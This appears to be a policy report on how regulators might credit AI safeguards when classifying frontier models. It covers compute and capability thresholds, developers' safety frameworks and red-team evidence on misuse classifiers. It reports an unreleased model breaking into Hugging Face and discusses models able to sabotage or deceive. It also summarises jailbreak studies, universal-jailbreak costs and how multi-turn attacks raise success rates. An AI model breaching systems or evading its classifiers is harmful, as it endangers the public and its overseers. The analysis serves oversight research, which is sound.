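Suppose a small model scores 15 without safeguards because it never learned much that would help an attacker. The guarded model in the example scores only 10, but it would score 100 if every safeguard failed, while the small model would still score 15. This difference justifies exempting a model because it lacks dangerous capabilities, but not because safeguards keep it from using them.

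Developers make the same distinction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "inability arguments" for claims that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, those arguments no longer justify releasing it, and the developer has to add safeguards.

SB 1047 shows how a law could decide which models need safeguards. The March 2024 version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others with similar performance. A developer could avoid the bill's main safeguard duties by reasonably ruling out that its model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one. These included helping to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks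 on critical infrastructure, if either would be significantly harder without the model. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

Under that definition, neither refusal training nor a classifier would have earned an exemption, because an expert with the weights could remove the refusal training and run the model without the classifier. A model that was weak at everything could have qualified. The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an error in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

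Committee amendments removed this exemption, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, calls the removal regrettable because it made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is a fair complaint for developers with large but harmless models. However, the bill let developers claim the exemption before training began, when there was no model to test, so the claim could only be a forecast.

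Filtering training data is hard to classify as either a safeguard or the absence of a capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between limiting access to an ability, removing it after the main training run, and preventing it from developing. Filtering belongs to the last group, which suggests a missing capability. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts measures applied to data as mitigations, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calls filtering a safeguard. The label matters less than how hard it is to restore the ability, and the evidence on that is mixed. Filtering resists fine-tuning better than refusal training does, but fine-tuning on the excluded data can still undo it.

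An official can't treat every recoverable ability as present, because almost any model could learn virology if someone trained it for long enough. To decide which abilities to count, the official can use SB 1047's comparison with what an attacker could do without the model. If restoring the ability to a filtered model takes about as much data, skill and money as teaching it to some other public model, the filtered model adds little danger. If it takes much less, the official should treat the ability as suppressed and count it towards risk before safeguards.

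New training methods may make the line harder to apply. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on storing each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology part learns from it. Deleting that part removed the knowledge about as well as leaving the text out of training. With four of these parts, a single training run produced a model that could be configured in 16 ways. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

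All 16 configurations have the same training compute. A developer could reasonably claim that a version without the virology part lacks the capability, but it would still hold the complete version, which someone could steal. The European Commission generally treats anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so it might classify all 16 together. A regulator could sensibly keep the complete model designated and lighten the duties that concern public use of the reduced version.

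### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Much of this dispute comes from using one threshold for several purposes. Heim and Koessler want compute to trigger scrutiny, but not to determine which mitigations a developer must adopt. They would attach less costly and less final requirements to crude measures such as compute, and reserve costlier and more final ones for measures that follow risk more closely.

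Koessler and colleagues keep the compute threshold as the first filter and add two more thresholds after it. A capability threshold is the main trigger for further safety measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and is the ideal basis for deciding whether those measures are enough. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a regulator to depend on a risk threshold.

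Because the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP crosses the compute threshold, its developer would have to notify the regulator, test the model without safeguards and protect its weights. If the tests showed that the model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, it would also cross the capability threshold, and the developer would have to add strong safeguards. The regulator could then use an estimate of risk after safeguards to help judge whether they were strong enough for the planned release. Compute and capability would already have determined the model's class, so the safeguards would affect only what the developer still had to do.

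Heim and Koessler would let a company relax its security if its model turns out to be weak or "can otherwise be proven to be sufficiently safe". But if that proof depends on safeguards that only work while the weights are secure, relaxing security would invalidate the proof, so the circularity argument applies here too.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for caution about risk estimates. There is little data on past incidents, and the worst events are rare. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In the example, a developer that blocks 75% of the harm but claims to block 85% reports a score of 15 instead of 25, and so escapes designation. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release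 of the weapon, so that no single assessor controls the result.

They would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and as one consideration among several when a company decides whether to release a model. Aviation can be stricter because it has far better statistics. Under American rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

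Many industries also use two limits where the example has one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk between the limits must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator in the example added a lower limit of 5, a model that scored 10 would be acceptable, but its developer would still have to reduce the risk and could not relax safeguards to save money just because the score was below 20.

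## How developers' safety frameworks link safeguards to capability levels

Large AI developers already classify their own models by dangerous capability, under safety frameworks they publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU.

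Most developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the developer assigns it to a level that requires particular safeguards and releases it only after senior staff judge those safeguards sufficient. If the example model crosses the biological threshold, its misuse classifier can make it eligible for release, but the model is still classed as above the threshold.

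Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly treat safeguards this way. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, took a different approach in 2025.

### Four frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) calls the company's main set of protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI used the April 2025 version for its 2026 models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines its capability levels for models without additional mitigations. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025.

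| Framework | One threshold | Needed for release | Security | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a chemical or biological weapon | Misuse classifiers, access controls for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks | At least the existing ASL-3 controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
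| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical for cyber: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well | A Critical standard that OpenAI had still to specify | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, in its September 2025 wording | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A written case that the safeguards are adequate | Roughly the second of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute | Internal governance bodies |
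| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant help towards a catastrophic attack, without making it possible | Mitigations that bring the risk down to Moderate | Access for a small team only, with protection against hacking | A leadership team |

Anthropic reports risk both before and after safeguards. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that discusses whether its models have crossed each threshold and estimates how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

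Release mode affects which safeguards a model needs, but not the model's level. Since October 2024, Anthropic has distinguished general access from internal use and access for trusted customers. Safeguards for general access had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while Anthropic relied on access controls and monitoring for the other two. Under the current policy, trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

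The latest revisions were uneven. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and lowered the minimum number of employees who must see its unredacted risk reports from nearly all staff to 200. Google DeepMind's April update introduced a stricter security standard and combined its categories for misaligned models and for automated machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticises the new governance section as thin and objects to the continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

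### Levels that depend on access or mitigations

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how the company uses a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic could keep a model below this threshold by denying it access to sensitive assets, without changing its abilities.

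The difference makes sense because a stranger can misuse a model's knowledge of biology from anywhere, but a model can sabotage a company's safety research only if it takes part in that research. However, an engineer under pressure to finish a project could move a model past the threshold in a day by granting it access, so a regulator who used this kind of trigger would have to monitor access continuously.

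Meta went further and let mitigations lower the risk level itself. It could release a model rated High only after mitigations had reduced the risk to Moderate. It rated a model Critical only if it could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. This approach gives safeguards full credit. Meta is known for publishing weights, and for a downloadable model, a Moderate rating earned this way would be reliable only if Meta had tested the model after hostile fine-tuning.

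### How OpenAI rated and released Astra

OpenAI's Astra shows the more common approach in practice. When OpenAI updated its framework, it explained that High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while Critical capability could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also control the risk during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems may do so during a test.

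OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cyber capability. In August 2026, after seeing test results and expert assessments of the unfinished Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it treated that doubt as enough reason to act. Anthropic had also acted without certainty in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

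OpenAI then paused work on Astra. Its framework didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need and called for a halt to development until the company had worked them out.

On 18 August OpenAI described some of its measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The most concrete was a new monitoring system, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. This adds about 20% to the computation. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, and had already applied it to Astra whenever the model used tools.

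The company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework as well.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first time the company had given any model that rating. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for release, covering both cyber abuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, defines the level in the same way, as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. The safeguards have since allowed OpenAI to release Astra models to the public, but they did not change the rating.

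A regulator could copy this approach directly. The developer would get permission to release the model, which is what it most wants from its safeguards, and the model's designation would still accurately describe what it could do without them.

The same events show that when safeguards depend on a model's capability level, rating the model too low can leave it without the safeguards it needs. The model that broke into Hugging Face was a different unreleased one, and OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A developer also has a financial reason to rate a model too low, since it would avoid paying for the extra computation that monitoring requires.

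*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, objects that the standard for safeguards at the High level is too vague, because "sufficiently" minimising the risk would be the right standard at any level of danger. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the document doesn't commit the company to any particular practice. OpenAI's handling of Astra partly supports the complaint. The company paused and added safeguards, but it decided what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting, and then judged for itself whether Astra met that standard.

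### A threshold met before any model crossed it

Anthropic's newest models raise a problem that Astra did not. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if that gain comes in a single year.

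Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

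Zinner also found two statements that Anthropic made a day apart in November. On the 9th, it wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On the 10th, it told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The two statements are compatible, because the second is about the company's research as a whole. But the second would be hard to apply under a law that designates individual models, because no existing model had clearly crossed the threshold and the models that might do so were still to come. To use a trigger like this, a regulator would have to place duties on the developer.

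Many of the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold apply to the company itself. They include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also promises an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits important information. The danger at this threshold is that AI development inside the company speeds up faster than people can supervise it, and a misuse classifier on the public interface would do little about that.

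On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy already allowed it to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and it could presumably end the pause on the same basis.

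### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AINews linked the clause to growing competition. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

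In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it split that promise into plans it would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable one, the company will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic does not firmly promise to delay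 if a careless rival is close behind, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each with a classifier that blocks harmful requests. If one company turns its classifier off, many of the attackers whom the other company refuses will use the first company's model instead. The second company's classifier then prevents much less harm than before, but still blocks some legitimate customers. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

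This is a reasonable argument about a single decision, but it works badly as a general rule. The developer has to judge whether the rival's model is comparable, and a model that matches its own at programming may be much worse at virology. Some attackers won't switch to the rival's model, because they don't know about it or can't get access to it. Once two companies have dropped a classifier, a third also has a stronger case for dropping its own, and each can truthfully report that it added little to the existing risk. When the first company restores its classifier, the others have no obligation to follow.

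Anthropic has a partial check on its use of the argument that its models add little to existing risk. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the risk report. The company must also publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how that analysis affected the decision.

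A regulator has much less need for the clause, because it can require safeguards from every developer in its market at once. The problem remains for foreign models and for weights already in circulation. For those, the EU Code offers a narrower precedent. It exempts closed models from security requirements if they are weaker than a model whose weights are public. The basis for that exemption lasts because the weights stay public, whereas a rival might soon restore a missing classifier.

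### What a regulator can borrow

Capability levels are the most useful part of developers' frameworks for a regulator to borrow. The regulator would set separate levels for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other risks, test the model without its safeguards, and apply the higher level when in serious doubt. Without that last rule, a developer would gain from inconclusive tests.

A written case for the safeguards is also worth requiring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company would like these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, but admits that the same rigour is hard to achieve for AI. Even an imperfect case would let an official trace which conclusions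 depend on which safeguard, and so which ones to reopen if the developer later weakened its classifier.

Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels because it found lists too rigid, and now relies on arguments about risk. Someone other than the developer then has to judge those arguments. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties decide which are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants legislation to include testing, auditing and outside evaluators embedded in companies. In a voluntary review, METR saw enough private data to challenge Anthropic's estimate, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version.

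Developers' freedom to rewrite their own rules should not carry over into regulation either. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of those changes were sensible, and the company says its automated-research threshold is difficult to define. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the main biological threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That may well be right, but the company was changing a standard it was about to have to meet.

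Developers are also separating their own policies from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties in California and the EU, and left the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider practices. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A regulator that wants to rely on a capability threshold therefore needs to put it in the rules or in the conditions of the designation. Developers could still propose changes as the science improves, but the old threshold would stay in force until the regulator approved a new one.

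## How to judge whether misuse safeguards hold

A developer that wants credit for a misuse classifier has to show that it works against people trying to beat it. Suppose the developer in the example reports that its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An official can't tell from that figure alone whether the developer tested the classifier on a list of questions it wrote itself or through months of red-teaming, in which skilled people try to break the safeguards.

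| Evidence | What the developer should report | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful tasks covered | Every topic tested, with separate results for each | A good average can hide a weak topic |
| Attackers | Their skill, hours, pay and knowledge of the system | Amateurs may miss what an expert finds in an afternoon |
| Success rate | The number of tries and the definition of success | A strict definition produces fewer successes |
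| Completeness of the help | How unlocked answers compare with the unguarded model's | A jailbreak may produce only vague or wrong answers |
| Wrongly blocked requests | The share of harmless requests blocked, overall and for specialists | A classifier that blocks everything stops every attack |
| Time to repair | The time from a report to a working fix | Attackers can use a known jailbreak until then |
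| Version tested | The exact model, safeguards and instructions | Users may get a different version |

The item in the last row can change a result considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's most capable public model that September, reports a test of single harmful requests with the misuse classifiers off. The model gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time through the plain programming interface, but only 0.5% in Anthropic's chat product, which adds safety instructions. A regulator that saw only the second figure would underestimate the failure rate for other companies' products by a factor of about eleven, unless those companies added similar instructions or the classifiers blocked the additional harmful responses.

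### What a test result can establish

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So the test rules out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. When every attempt fails, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show a rate below 0.01%.

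Attackers can also try many times. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even with a 99.9% block rate, it is about 10%. Anthropic repaired a classifier for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and the new version blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the repair "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a large improvement, but an attacker who kept trying might still get through.

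Both calculations assume that each try is independent, which is rarely true. Some attackers do worse than the calculations imply. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker facing a 99% block rate has only an 18% chance of getting anything through before losing the account. Repeating a request that the classifier has already blocked may achieve nothing. For the same reason, blocking 1,000 small variations on one attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguards hold than blocking 1,000 different attacks.

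Other attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single requests and with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, though the rate fell for a few models. Attackers can also choose the topic where safeguards are weakest. If a classifier blocks every request on nine topics and 90% of requests on a tenth, it blocks 99% on average when each topic gets the same number of requests, but an attacker may care only about the tenth.

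Whether misuse safeguards hold depends most on whether people share jailbreaks. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Once that person posts it online, the other 999 can use it with little skill of their own. A regulator therefore needs to know how hard it is for even one person to find a universal jailbreak, as well as how often an ordinary attempt fails.

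### Anthropic's classifier studies

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the company invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that screened both requests and answers. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

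None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard, so a looser definition of success could have changed the main finding. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues set such a demanding target because a novice making a weapon would need help with many steps. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The steps in a real project are not independent or equally difficult, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a few successful answers are much less serious than a universal jailbreak.

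The prototype classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype did not attack the newer version, so the best-known result applies to the prototype alone.

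These results are out of date, because Anthropic later found weaknesses in that generation of classifiers and built three successors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the successors with the earlier generation. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

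| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the main test | 0.036% |
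| Probe of the model's internal activity, with a classifier for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None | 0.050% |

The last system, which Anthropic tried on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, needs only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. This reduction matters because a company is much less likely to switch off a safeguard that takes almost no computation to run. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system.

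The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme between some of the tests, and the systems guarded different models.

"None" in the table refers only to that programme. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. An official who saw only the paid programme's results would have overestimated that system's strength.

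A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. That loss protects the public, since a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less, so a developer shouldn't assume that every jailbroken model performs poorly.

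### What outside testers have found

Developers have an interest in good results, so tests by others deserve more weight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but jailbreaking some of them took much more effort than before. An expert needed 10 minutes to unlock help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

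Seven hours is still only one working day, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also notes that its measure doesn't capture whether the unlocked information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of expert effort a less useful measure.

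The strength of safeguards also varies widely between models and topics. The UK AI Security Institute found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and that models were often much easier to break on topics other than biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the institute's researchers attributes the gains in safeguard strength to targeted investment by companies. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer with a highly capable model has strong safeguards.

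For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models in July and calculated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the costs for the two weaker models.

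| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These prices assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found that for some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. A good score therefore means that a model resisted a particular set of known attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held up, to help with cyberattacks.

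Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working exploit after a weaker model had supplied essential parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. That prediction may be right, but a regulator should ask for a comparison of how weaker models perform with and without Fable 5.1.

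Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers have both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the earlier shortcut, no successes in 100 independent tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. Anthropic calls jailbreaking these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a new version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so after ten weeks these results described an older model.

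### The cost of wrongly blocked requests

A developer can make almost any classifier look stronger by having it block more. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Officials comparing two classifiers should therefore look at how many attacks each stops when both wrongly block the same share of harmless requests.

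A low overall refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for some users. Suppose a classifier for biological weapons refuses 0.05% of all requests, and 1% of all requests are about biology. If all the refused requests are about biology, the classifier refuses 5% of biology requests. A biologist who sends 40 a day would have two refused, while most other users would never notice the classifier. Developers also report rates in different units. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 came into effect in under 5% of sessions at launch. A session can contain many requests, so an official can't compare that figure with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

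Fable 5.1's safeguards hurt its performance even on work unrelated to security. Anthropic offers the same model with looser safeguards to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks.

Safeguards can also create a security risk by hindering the people who defend computer networks. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that restrictive models slow down security teams during an attack, while the attackers use models without such limits. Bianco writes for Cisco, which sells security products, but the point is sound. If a classifier stops one attacker but delays a hundred hospitals in repairing their systems, the public may be no safer.

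These complaints put pressure on developers to loosen their classifiers. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change reduced safety little or not at all if the classifier had become better at recognising harmless questions, but if Anthropic had simply made it more lenient, more attacks would get through. The fall in blocked requests doesn't show which happened, so a regulator that had given credit for the old classifier would need the changed one tested against a new round of attacks.

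### How much credit the record supports

The case for giving safeguards credit is that the best ones now stop many people who would have succeeded in misusing a model two years ago. Experts need hours or days, or thousands of dollars, to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models, which once took minutes. Companies also wrongly block far fewer requests than they did in early 2025. A safeguard that someone eventually breaks can still be useful, because it delays the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. A regulator that ignores safeguards treats a model that costs $58 to break the same as one that costs more than $14,000.

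The case against lowering a designation because of safeguards relies on the same tests. Testers keep finding universal jailbreaks, no developer claims that its safeguards are unbreakable, and one new technique can make a year of results obsolete. An attacker who fails on one model can also try another. A designation normally lasts for months or years, and nobody has shown that a classifier will resist new attacks for that long.

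On balance, the evidence justifies some credit for safeguards, but only for the topic and model version that testers attacked, and only while new attacks keep failing. Strong results on biological weapons show very little about protection against cyberattacks. A high cost per jailbreak doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how many people would be willing to pay that cost and what they could do afterwards.

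### From test results to expected harm

A safety case for safeguards tries to establish whether they hold by breaking one broad claim about risk into narrower claims that testers and experts can check. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full example for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than a fixed limit.

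The developer first has experts write requests that a real attacker would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the guarded model, and the developer records how long each answer takes to get. Actual account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells the red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The developer uses these times to estimate how much the safeguards delay an attacker.

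Clymer and colleagues convert the time needed to get past safeguards into expected harm per year. They multiply the number of attempts each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do. The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, and the time they spend getting past safeguards leaves them less time to work on the weapon.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. Ninety of them give up after a month and ten continue for six months. The safeguards cost each of them three months. With invented chances of success, the calculation looks like this:

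| Situation | Chance of success for the 90 | Chance of success for the 10 | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 10% | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |
| Guarded assistant | 0% | 4% | 0.4 |

The safeguards stop all of the less determined attackers and leave the others with three useful months instead of six. They prevent 1.5 successful attacks a year, or nearly 80% of the total. But the guarded assistant still adds 0.39 attacks a year compared with having no assistant. The regulator has to multiply that number by the damage per attack and compare the result with its limit.

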